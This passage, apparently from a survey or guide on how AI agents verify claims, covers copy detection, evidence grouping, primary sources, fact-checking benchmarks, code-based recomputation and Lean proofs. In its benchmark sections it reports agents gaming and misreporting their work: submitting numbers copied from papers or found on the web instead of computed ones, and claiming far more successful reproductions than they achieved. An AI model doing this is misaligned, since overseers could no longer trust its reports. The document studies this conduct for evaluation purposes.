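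This method requires knowing which answers are mistakes, but the purpose of detecting copies is to find the right answers. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two problems. In the first round, the program has no information about which shared answers are true. It gives Sources 1 and 2 an 87 percent probability of dependence because they agree on three of five people, and it gives Sources 3, 4 and 5 a 99 percent probability. It then counts votes, giving a probable copier a fraction of a vote rather than none because some of its entries may be its own. For Halevy, Google gets 1.30 votes and Washington gets 1.24, even though three sources list Washington.

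Once Google is the accepted answer, Sources 1 and 2 no longer appear to share a mistake, so in the second round the probability that they are dependent falls to 18 percent and Google's total rises to 1.85. The vote is now right about everyone except Carey. The program gets Carey right too when it also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate on other entries.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. Majority voting was right for 71 percent of these. Copy detection raised that to 83 percent, and the full method, which also considered each shop's accuracy and treated similar spellings as partial agreement, reached 89 percent.

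A search agent will seldom have hundreds of comparable entries from each website, but it may still find a few shared errors that suggest copying, such as the misspelt town that linked two of the swimming-pool pages to the newsletter. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this method is weakest when the copied source is good, because there are few mistakes to copy. Common misconceptions can also look like signs of copying, because many people make the same mistake independently.

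### Grouping records without losing details

Keeping only the earliest report works for reprints, but it loses information when reports from one source contain different details. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes combining the reports instead. A separate program first groups the retrieved passages that belong together. The method then deletes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages and gives the model one record per group.

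One study tested four small open-weight models on real yes-or-no questions with evidence on both sides. Each model saw either one 40-word passage from a document or four different ones combined into a single record. Seeing all four raised the probability that the model chose the answer the document supported by 3 to 30 percentage points. A filter that kept only one passage would have lost that added support.

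Presenting the same 160 words as four separate records raised the probability by a further 10 to 33 points. When Liu and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by merging passages from four different sources into one record, the probability fell by 9 to 32 points.

Some of the effect came from formatting, since four records have more headings and separators than one. When the researchers gave both versions the same length and number of slots, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and 12 of the 16 were clearly above zero.

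An agent needs to identify which reports share an origin, not just get the number of groups right. Suppose two pages say a bridge is safe, two say it is unsafe, and all four come from two inspections. If both "safe" pages come from one inspection and both "unsafe" pages from the other, the inspectors disagreed. If each inspection produced one page of each kind, somebody has probably misreported both inspections, and the agent should read the originals. Both cases have two groups of two pages. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the same records, in the same number of groups of the same sizes, can represent different evidence.

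Even when the grouping is correct, the model may weigh the groups incorrectly. In a second test, with invented products, splitting one source's material into four records raised its influence on three models but slightly lowered it on Mistral-7B. With four independent sources, splitting raised the probability for Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

A system can instead tell the model what the grouping means. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several pages repeat an invented claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum guess. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of them. In a test on 30 scenarios, it still did so in 22 after receiving a map of which page cited which, but in none after receiving the conclusion that the map supported. When four older OpenAI models received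 a correct conclusion and a short briefing instead of the pages, they accepted none of 400 weakly sourced claims and all 384 claims backed by independent records.

The stronger models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 needed less help and presented none of the 100 weak claims as established. But the weak source's own text often revealed that it was weak. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only the citations, just three of the twelve models tested (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) responded strongly to the difference between one origin and two.

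### Honest lookalikes and coordinated sources

Two identical reports that City won a football match 2–1 may come from two reporters who were there, or one may be a reprint of the other. No program can always tell which from the text alone. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that identical sets of reports can justify different levels of confidence, depending on where they came from.

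Bara also tested this with reports that a language model wrote from invented documents. Changing how similar the reports looked shifted a deduplication program's average count of sources by 1.4. A fourfold change in the true number of underlying documents shifted it by only 0.04, which could be chance. The program was measuring how similar the reports looked, which in this test was almost unrelated to whether they came from the same document.

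Comparing meaning instead of words can catch reworded copies, but it may also mistake independent reports for copies. On Liu and colleagues' invented product reviews, MinHash found none of the 96 groups of reworded records from one source. A sentence-embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, found all of them without merging any independent records. But the independent records there described different things, such as laboratory results and service data. In real news, Metales and colleagues found that embedding models rated independent reports of an event almost as close to the original report as rewrites of that report.

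Merging independent reports because they look alike makes a judge reject more true claims. In the simulation, raising the rate of false merges from 5 to 30 percent reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted from 49 to 42 percent. On real articles, the novelty test wrongly merged only 1.2 percent of the independent chains.

Sources that agree on a lie without copying each other are harder to handle, as the last row of the filter's results shows. Without a judge, a rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains let through 99 percent of these lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one chain. Coordinated sources can also disguise themselves by copying only some of their entries. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, even 1,000 sources that copied everything from one falsifier could not overturn a single true answer against 25 ordinary sources,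 but six were enough when the copiers made up half of their other entries at random.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking at evidence outside the text, including agency credits, who owns each outlet and how soon one report followed another. Systems that record where their information came from can apply a stricter test, such as the rule for agent memory in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) that two records are independent only if they share no original source. If two outlets secretly agree on a false story, they may leave no record of it, and an agent can then expose the lie only by checking the claim itself.

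## Reading the primary source

Often the most direct way for an agent to check a claim is to read the document in which somebody first recorded the evidence. It can do this in six steps:

1. Split the claim into parts that can each be true or false, such as who did something, when, and how much of it.
2. Follow the citations back from the pages that state the claim. If a page has no link, search for the name, number or phrase that it attributes to somebody else.
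3. Open the document closest to the original evidence, which is usually the earliest.
4. Find the passage that bears on each part, and read enough around it to learn what the writer counted and over what period.
5. Compare the passage with the claim, part by part.
6. Ask whether the passage records evidence, such as a measurement, or only cites someone else. If it only cites someone, follow that citation too.

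### A source that supports a weaker claim

According to Search Engine Journal, when a Google AI Overview running on Gemini 3 was right, the web page it linked to as a source failed to support the claim 56 percent of the time, up from 37 percent with Gemini 2. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the same two percentages, and TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* repeats the 37 percent figure.

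All three outlets credit Oumi, an AI company that ran the analysis at the request of The New York Times. Oumi's own account is by Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. It appeared after the newspaper's article but is closer to the evidence, so an agent that simply opened the oldest page would have stopped too early. Webb compares the two models on 158 questions:

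| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, sources support every statement | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported statement | 37% | 56% |

Each column adds up to 100, so 37 and 56 percent are shares of all the answers. The three outlets present them as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be 42 and 60 percent. The outlets probably copied this small mistake from a common source.

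The meaning of "unsupported" matters more. Oumi put an overview in the bottom row if the sources failed to support even one statement in it, including details the user hadn't asked for. The sources may still have supported the answer itself. Webb's figures therefore show that most of the correct Gemini 3 overviews contained something their sources did not support, which is a weaker claim than Search Engine Journal's. The 19-point rise between the two models is still credible, because with 158 questions each percentage could be off by only about 8 points.

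Webb's post reports the company's own counts, so it is the primary source. But an outsider can't fully repeat the count because Oumi has not released the model used to judge whether the sources supported each statement.

Sometimes the dates alone show that a cited source can't support a claim. Search Engine Journal describes a Grokipedia entry that said the singer Feist's father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 article.

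When an agent finds no support for a claim in a source, it has no more reason to believe the claim than it did before it read the reports, but it has not shown that the claim is false.

Professional fact-checkers rely heavily on tracing claims to their sources. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) studied how the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false claims. For 49 of the claims, the fact-checkers had to establish what the claim was based on. They refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

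One of the false claims, that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't mention the claim, so it is useful evidence only to someone who knows the claim came from it. Another was that a Dutch protest, actually about gas extraction, was against COVID-19 measures. An agent that searches only for pages contradicting such claims may find none, because pages written before a claim appeared don't discuss it.

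### A benchmark made from real fact-checks

Most automated fact-checking systems use retrieval-augmented generation to give a verdict on a claim instead of answering a question. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduced a widely used benchmark for such systems, built from 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim has one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

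One claim in the benchmark, that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions, has the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking." Annual emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2018.

Paid annotators wrote down the evidence about each claim as questions and answers, with links to web pages, and gave a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and these questions and answers, then gave a second verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators tried again, and the researchers dropped the claim if the new annotators disagreed too.

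In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues describe the evidence store they added for that year's contest so that teams wouldn't have to pay for a search engine. The store held an average of 955 documents per claim, including the annotators' sources and many irrelevant pages found by searching with altered names, dates and events.

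A system earned credit for a claim only if it gave the right verdict and found adequate evidence. To judge the evidence, the organisers matched each of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs with at most one of the system's and scored each match from 0 to 1 for similar wording. They used the matching with the highest total and divided that total by the number of annotators' pairs. The evidence was adequate if the result was at least 0.25. For example, if an annotator wrote three pairs and the matches scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the result was 0.8/3 = 0.27, so the evidence was adequate. The winning system, InFact, earned credit on 63 percent of the claims.

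Similarity in wording was a poor measure of the retrieved evidence. When people rated how well a sample of that evidence covered the annotators' evidence, their ratings had almost no correlation with the similarity score. In one case, a system received a high score for evidence that was worded like the annotators' but contradicted their numbers.

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, therefore had a language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and count how many of them the system's evidence supported. The system's evidence now had to support more than half of these facts. The new score correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings of coverage. The best system scored only 33 percent, which doesn't show that fact-checking systems got worse, because the claims were new, the measure was different, and the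 rules required small models that could run on a single graphics card and check a claim in a minute.

Results from the 2025 contest also suggest that splitting a claim into questions helps with finding evidence. In a set of 20 claims, searching for the claim itself turned up complete evidence for 6. Searching with a model's questions did so for 9, and with the annotators' questions for 16. The annotators had an advantage because they had read the fact-checkers' articles.

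### Finding the verdict instead of the evidence

A system tested on old claims can find the fact-checker's published verdict and repeat it. Glockner and colleagues call this *leaked* evidence, meaning information that did not exist until somebody had checked the claim. They searched MultiFC, an earlier collection of claims and search results, for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found leaked evidence for about 70 percent of 16,244 false or misleading claims. When they manually checked 100 claims for which the search had found no leaks, they found leaked evidence for 32.

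Removing the fact-checkers' own pages does not solve the problem, because other sites copy their verdicts. One leak in MultiFC was a Pinterest page mentioning "fake news reports" that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group.

To see whether models exploit leaks, Glockner and colleagues trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results alone, without showing it the claims. It was right for 59 percent of the claims with leaked evidence and 23 percent of the others. They confirmed the effect by testing the same claims with and without the leaks.

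Using a published fact-check is sensible when a user asks about an old claim, but a new claim may not have one yet. A high score on a leaky benchmark may therefore show only that a system can find a fact-checker's work. Chatbots did this when they corrected their answers after Full Fact had published.

To try to prevent this, AVeriTeC allows only evidence that was online before the claim appeared and excludes the fact-checking article itself. The rule is imperfect because search engines sometimes get a page's date wrong, and one organisation may check a claim before another does. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6 percent of the answers in the development set, which teams use to tune their systems, still came from fact-checking sites.

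The 2024 contest had a more serious leak. For some of the last 1,215 test claims, a date-format error let pages published after the claims into the evidence store, including articles that fact-checked those same claims. InFact scored 64 percent on the last 1,215 claims and 61 percent on the rest. The leak may not explain the difference, because one system that used Google instead of the store also did slightly better on the last 1,215. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

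Models may also have memorized a verdict in training, so the 2025 contest used claims from 2024, which were less likely to be in their training data. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53 percent of the development claims without any evidence. InFact, which combines the same model with the evidence store, was right on 72 percent. But 61 percent of those claims are labeled "refuted", so a program that always gave that verdict would have scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence. This is a good reason to require evidence as well as a verdict.

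Some recent systems still search the fact-checking sites that their test claims come from. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that splits a claim into smaller ones and chooses where to look for evidence on each. Its options include Wikipedia, scientific papers, social media, and fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, the agent was right on 62 percent of claims from a dataset called LIAR and 72 percent from a second one called PolitiFact. PolitiFact had already judged the claims in both datasets, so the agent could have looked up the answers.

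Wang and colleagues also removed groups of sources to see which ones mattered. Without fact-checking sites and Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 80 to 57 percent. These percentages match a set of 30 claims the researchers had collected, so the number of right answers fell from 24 to 17. The agent still judged 9 of the 12 false claims correctly, so all the losses were on true and uncertain claims. Repeating published debunkings therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test can't separate the causes because it used so few claims and removed Wikipedia too.

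ToE also labels each document as a primary report or a republication, which an agent needs to know to avoid counting copies as separate sources. But the paper lists only each document's stance, source type, relevance and credibility as inputs to the network that scores a claim, not this label.

### Checking a claim against many scientific papers

For many scientific claims, no single document settles the matter. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they keep an organised record of what they have read and use it to decide what to look for next.

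One set of 718 claims comes from five databases that experts maintain. One claim is that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. The databases' records determine whether each claim counts as supported or refuted, and an agent can also answer that it is uncertain.

The ProClaim agent extracts facts from papers and stores them in a file outside the language model's input. Each fact has a link to its paper and a note on whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The agent checks this file before searching again. A small trained program, called the judge, scores from 0 to 1 whether the file holds enough evidence. ProClaim stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

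The researchers compared ProClaim with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex. All three used the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same paper-search tools. The table shows how often each agent's verdict matched the databases. An answer of "uncertain" counts as a miss.

| Subject | Claims | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 101 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
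| Molecules that bind to cell receptors | 305 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Control of genes | 125 | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 85 | 52% | 22% | 19% |
| Planets around other stars | 102 | 66% | 55% | 57% |
| All | 718 | 73% | 68% | 68% |

ProClaim's overall lead is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 85 claims about nuclei. The general-purpose agents answered "uncertain" to about 60 percent of these. Since 77 of the 85 are true, an agent that always answered "supported" would have scored 91 percent on them. Without the nuclear claims, the table implies about 75 percent for ProClaim and 74 percent for each of the others.

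A second experiment, on 200 of the claims, gives stronger evidence for keeping a record. Ai and colleagues gave the model the papers that ProClaim had found, in different forms. The model agreed with the databases on 65 percent of the claims when it read the abstracts, 70 percent with full texts where available, and 77 percent with the extracted facts. An agent that searched for papers but kept them only in its own input agreed with the databases on 60 percent.

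The decision to stop also mattered. On the same 200 claims, ProClaim reached 77 percent with the trained judge and 65 percent when the researchers instead told it to use all four rounds, though it sometimes stopped early despite that instruction.

The study also shows the risk of relying on a single paper. For 406 of the biology claims, the researchers gave the model one abstract that experts had used as a reference. Its verdict matched the database 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when it had five abstracts from an ordinary search. In both cases the model too often treated a lack of support as a refutation. It might have done better with the full paper than with the abstract, but ProClaim, which searched repeatedly, matched the database on nearly 80 percent of the same claims.

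A claim can agree with a database and still be false. Claims about gene regulation count as supported when at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect. An agent could therefore score well here by counting papers that agree, even though those papers could share data or methods.

### How often citations support an answer

An answer with links looks as though somebody has already traced the claim to its source, so it matters whether the links are right. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. Google's ordinary search returned the original article in its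 first three results for every excerpt.

The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Some invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. But the test measured whether a tool could identify an article, not whether an article supported an answer. The tools have also changed a lot since then.

For its larger test, in early 2026, Oumi searched Google with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. It could analyse 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to judge whether the cited passages supported each statement.

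About 91 percent of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported. The cited passages supported 67 percent of the 4,876 individual statements. The figure for whole overviews is lower partly because a single unsupported statement keeps an overview from counting as fully supported.

The true level of support could be higher. Oumi's model had only the linked passage and the page's title and address, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page. Gemini may also have used pages that Google did not list. In both cases, a reader who followed the link would still have trouble checking the statement. Webb reports that a manual check of 25 correct overviews found few errors by Oumi's model, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

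Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people normally search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. That answers the point about errors, but not the one about ordinary searches. Oumi also has a commercial interest because it sells tools for building models like the one that did the judging.

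Training can improve citations. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open-weight models to assess each retrieved document before answering. The model first writes whether each document supports an answer and picks out its key fact. It then describes any conflicts between the documents and either answers with citations or declines to answer.

With a 40-word prompt, at most 11 percent of the claims in the untrained models' answers cited a document that supported them. After training, 86 to 88 percent did. The short prompt may exaggerate the improvement, because a well-supported claim didn't count if the model left out the citation. The trained models were also much better at declining to answer when the documents were inadequate, including with longer prompts. On a scale where 1 means declining in exactly the right cases, the untrained models scored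 at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.83.

### When the source is missing, out of context or wrong

An agent cannot always open the document it needs. Of the 8,000 fact-checking articles that AVeriTeC's designers started with, 802 were dead or behind a paywall. Pages that a person can read may come out blank when software extracts the text. In the 2025 evidence store, claims had an average of 1,019 web addresses, of which only 593 yielded usable text. One team in the 2024 contest found that the software had failed to extract at least one of the annotators' sources for 297 of the 500 development claims. Another team added tools for reading PDFs and video transcripts and had the best retrieval score in the contest.

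When a web page has changed or disappeared, an agent may still find an archived copy. AVeriTeC's annotators cited live web pages, so the designers saved a copy of each one in the Internet Archive. If an agent can find neither the original nor an archived copy, it should report that it relied on a secondary source.

A claim can lose its context even when its source is still available. "We have 21 million unemployed" can't be checked without a country and a date. Glockner and colleagues describe a claim that 90 percent of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, which fact-checkers traced to a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. An agent that looked only for the matching number could have found it in that document and accepted an outdated figure as current. The agent needs to record the date and scope of the evidence along with the number.

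Finally, the primary source may be wrong. In Ai and colleagues' collection, 47 of the 102 claims about planets concern objects that astronomers announced as planets but later work refuted or found to be false positives. Another claim in the collection describes a state of the nucleus niobium-86, with a half-life of about 56 seconds, that physicists reported and later showed not to exist. An agent that followed the citations back to the source would find a real paper reporting a real measurement, but its answer would still be wrong.

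To catch such errors, the agent also has to look for corrections, retractions and later studies that cite the original paper. This works only if somebody has already found the mistake. If nobody has, the agent would need to get new observations or, if the error is in the calculation, rerun the analysis.

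## Recomputing a result by running code

An agent can recompute a claim if the claim follows from data or definitions by steps a computer can carry out. Such claims include arithmetic, statistics from public datasets, a model's score on a published benchmark, a program's behaviour on a given input, and mathematical theorems. No program can recompute what two ministers agreed in private or whether a tax is fair. The hospital that holds patients' records could recompute a claim about them, but an outside agent could not.

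### Four levels of recomputation

There are several ways to recompute a result, and each catches different errors. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework by the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson that separates work on the original data from work on new data. With the original data, a checker can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or test whether other reasonable choices change the result. Checking a proof by machine is a further level that applies only to theorems.

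| Level | Errors it can catch | Errors it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on their data | Misreported or invented numbers, missing files | Mistakes in the code, the data and the method |
| Write new code for the same data | Coding mistakes, steps missing from the paper | Mistakes in the data and the method |
| Analyse new data | Flukes and faults in the first dataset | Flaws in the method, such as a leading survey question |
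| Check a formal proof by machine | Any invalid step in that proof | A formal statement that does not mean what its author intended |

### A mistake that a rerun repeats

Suppose a study compares 200 people who took a job-training course with 200 who did not. The data file lists each person's annual income, or the code 999,996 if they refused to answer. Of the people who took the course, four refused and the other 196 gave incomes that average $30,000. All 200 people who did not take the course answered, and their incomes average $31,000.

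The authors forgot to remove the refusals, so their program calculated the average income of the course-takers as

(196 × 30,000 + 4 × 999,996) / 200 = 49,400

The paper reports that people who took the course earn 59 percent more. An agent that reruns the paper's program will also get 59 percent. If the agent instead writes its own program and leaves out the refusals, it will find that people who took the course earn 3 percent less.

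The disagreement alone does not show which program is wrong. The agent has to find where their calculations differ. Here, one program averages 200 incomes and the other averages 196. The agent can then look at the four extra rows and find the meaning of 999,996 in the survey's documentation. An agent that wrote a new program without reading the documentation would probably repeat the mistake. Neither program could detect whether people had lied about their incomes.

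The code 999,996 comes from the 1996 International Social Survey Programme, which used it for missing household incomes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents reanalysed data that included this survey. The original paper and its supplement did not explain how the original authors had handled the code or made three other choices about the data. The agents made different reasonable guesses, and the number of respondents in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. The original authors' archived program settled all four questions. An agent can therefore learn from the original program, but it should write its own first so that it doesn't copy the authors' mistakes.

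### Rerunning published code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) was an early test of whether agents could rerun published research. It contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, an agent receives a paper's code, data and a file of basic instructions. It must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that the best agent in 2024 answered 60 percent of the easiest tasks correctly and 19 percent of the hardest.

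Agents have since almost solved the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected the hardest level, which left 39 tasks, 16 of them from medicine. The best agent got all 39 right, and the next four each got 38. Better models explain only part of this rise. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 27 percent on the original hard tasks, but the same model scored 85 percent on the corrected tasks when it ran inside Codex, which manages its tools differently.

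The high scores also led Nadgir and colleagues to look more closely at what the agents were doing. They found errors in 15 of the original 45 hard tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the answer from an earlier run. Even on the corrected tasks, one agent with an empty data folder searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

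When a paper's original code failed, agents that repaired the specific fault succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for agents that rewrote the program. But the benchmark takes its answers from the original code, so a rewrite that removed a mistake would count as a failure. The scores therefore measure how well an agent can repeat a result, not whether it can tell that the result is wrong.

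Alizadeh and colleagues built a larger test for social science, with 221 tasks from 54 papers. They kept only results that were identical when people ran the code three times, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Because of this selection, the scores measure the agents' performance and can't be used to estimate how much of social science is reproducible. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex.

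| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93% | 62% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78% | 36% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given only code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper as well | 63% | 90% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper and a prompt to match it | 70% | 60% |

The agents did slightly better overall when they could read the paper, but they also began to answer impossible tasks with numbers from its text. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the danger of a prompt that asks for results close to the published ones, and their figures support this for Codex. For Claude Code, access to the paper was enough to cause the problem. The prompt made no clear difference, since 63 and 70 percent are only two answers apart when ten tasks are run three times each.

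Agents may also recognise a famous result. On the social-science papers in CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both answered every question correctly when they could see titles and authors' names. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed these, Claude Code answered 89 percent correctly and Codex 76 percent. The agents had probably got some of their earlier answers by identifying the paper instead of running its code.

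Rerunning code has become quick enough to do routinely. Nadgir and colleagues randomly assigned five researchers to reproduce results from 20 papers with or without an AI agent. Researchers working without an agent took 2.1 times as long, and a fifth of their sessions reached the three-hour limit. The agent completed the work without help in 19 of the 25 sessions that used one.

### Writing new code for the same data

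*Read the Paper, Write the Code* tested the second level on 48 papers in economics and political science. People had already confirmed that the authors' code reproduced the results, so every paper had passed the first level. A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods without the results, and another program blanked out the numbers in the paper's tables. Agents then received the description, the data and the empty tables, and had to write code to fill in the tables.

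Most of the numbers of interest were regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing changes with another. Between 75 and 91 percent of each agent's coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68 percent, so the weakest agents did not do much better than that. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the program OpenCode, over 80 percent of coefficients were also within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, roughly the margin researchers allow for random error.

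The largest share of the discrepancies came from papers that described their own code incompletely or incorrectly. One paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties, and an agent took the value 100 to mean Democrats when the correct value was 200. Rerunning the original program would not have revealed the omission. An incomplete description doesn't mean that the finding is false, though. A language model assigned the causes of the discrepancies, and when people reviewed 49 of its labels, they confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10.

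An agent's own code also varies from one attempt to the next. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 of the papers, 25 to 32 percent of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 standard errors. One failed attempt to match a published number is therefore weak evidence against it. The agent should try again and then trace the difference to a particular line of code or choice.

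Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from scratch and graded 8,316 separate steps, using criteria developed with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21 percent. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, asking them to reproduce one central number from each.

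| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | 15% |

Even when the authors had released everything, these rates are far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to run, while here the agents had to adapt the code to a different computer system. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current agents would probably do better.

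The agents overstated their successes in some cases and understated them in others. They claimed 128 successes in 400 attempts, but the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, ignored these claims. It traced each number to the run that had produced it and gave no credit for numbers the agent had copied from the paper or typed into the code. Three people graded the runs without seeing its scores, and its agreement with them on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

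In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method but never tested any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rewrite a method usually ran such a test before starting a compute-intensive run. An agent can legitimately compare one component's output with a number in the paper to find mistakes in its own code, as long as the final result still comes from running the experiment.

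### Finding errors by recalculating

In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full text of 111 physics papers and asked it to repeat their calculations. The papers predict the properties of materials from quantum mechanics, so an agent with the right software can recompute them. For 76 percent of the 571 numerical claims the agent could recompute, its result was within 5 percent of the paper's value.

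Without being asked, the agent also raised serious concerns about the methods of 47 papers. It raised 85 of its 88 concerns only after running a calculation. One paper reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts between two energy levels in a layer of tungsten disulfide, but the agent calculated 429. Its result for a similar material, molybdenum disulfide, was within 2 percent of the paper's, which suggests that the agent's setup was sound. Laboratory measurements of the disputed gap, which Huang looked up afterwards, range from 400 to 410. Without the second material and the measurements, a reader could not have told whether the agent or the paper was wrong.

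The study probably understates what an agent can find by reading. The prompt asked the agent for calculations, not criticism. In an earlier test that Huang cites, models found about 21 percent of known serious errors from the text alone. The 88 concerns are also the agent's objections, not confirmed mistakes. Still, some discrepancies only appear when there is a second number to compare.

Reading the code can help too. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical reports found faults that human reviewers had not raised. These faults included results typed into a report that did not match the output of the submitted code, a mismatch that rerunning the code would also expose.

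*ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers the third level, new data, with 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. An agent has to find suitable data itself before it can run the analysis, and it earns partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints. A different result is harder to interpret at this level, because the first finding may have been a fluke or may never have applied to the people in the new data.

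### Checking proofs in Lean

Machine checking is the strongest form of recomputation for theorems. Mathematicians can write both theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step of a proof follows from Lean's rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Unlike a statistical recalculation, which covers one dataset, a proof covers every case to which the theorem applies.

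On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that none of the three came with Lean code. Around 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts included Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign.

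But the kernel certifies only the formal statement, so a person must still confirm that it matches what the paper's author meant. The Xena Project illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

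A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. If someone stated the theorem only for values of n that are both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true because no such n exists. Lean would accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

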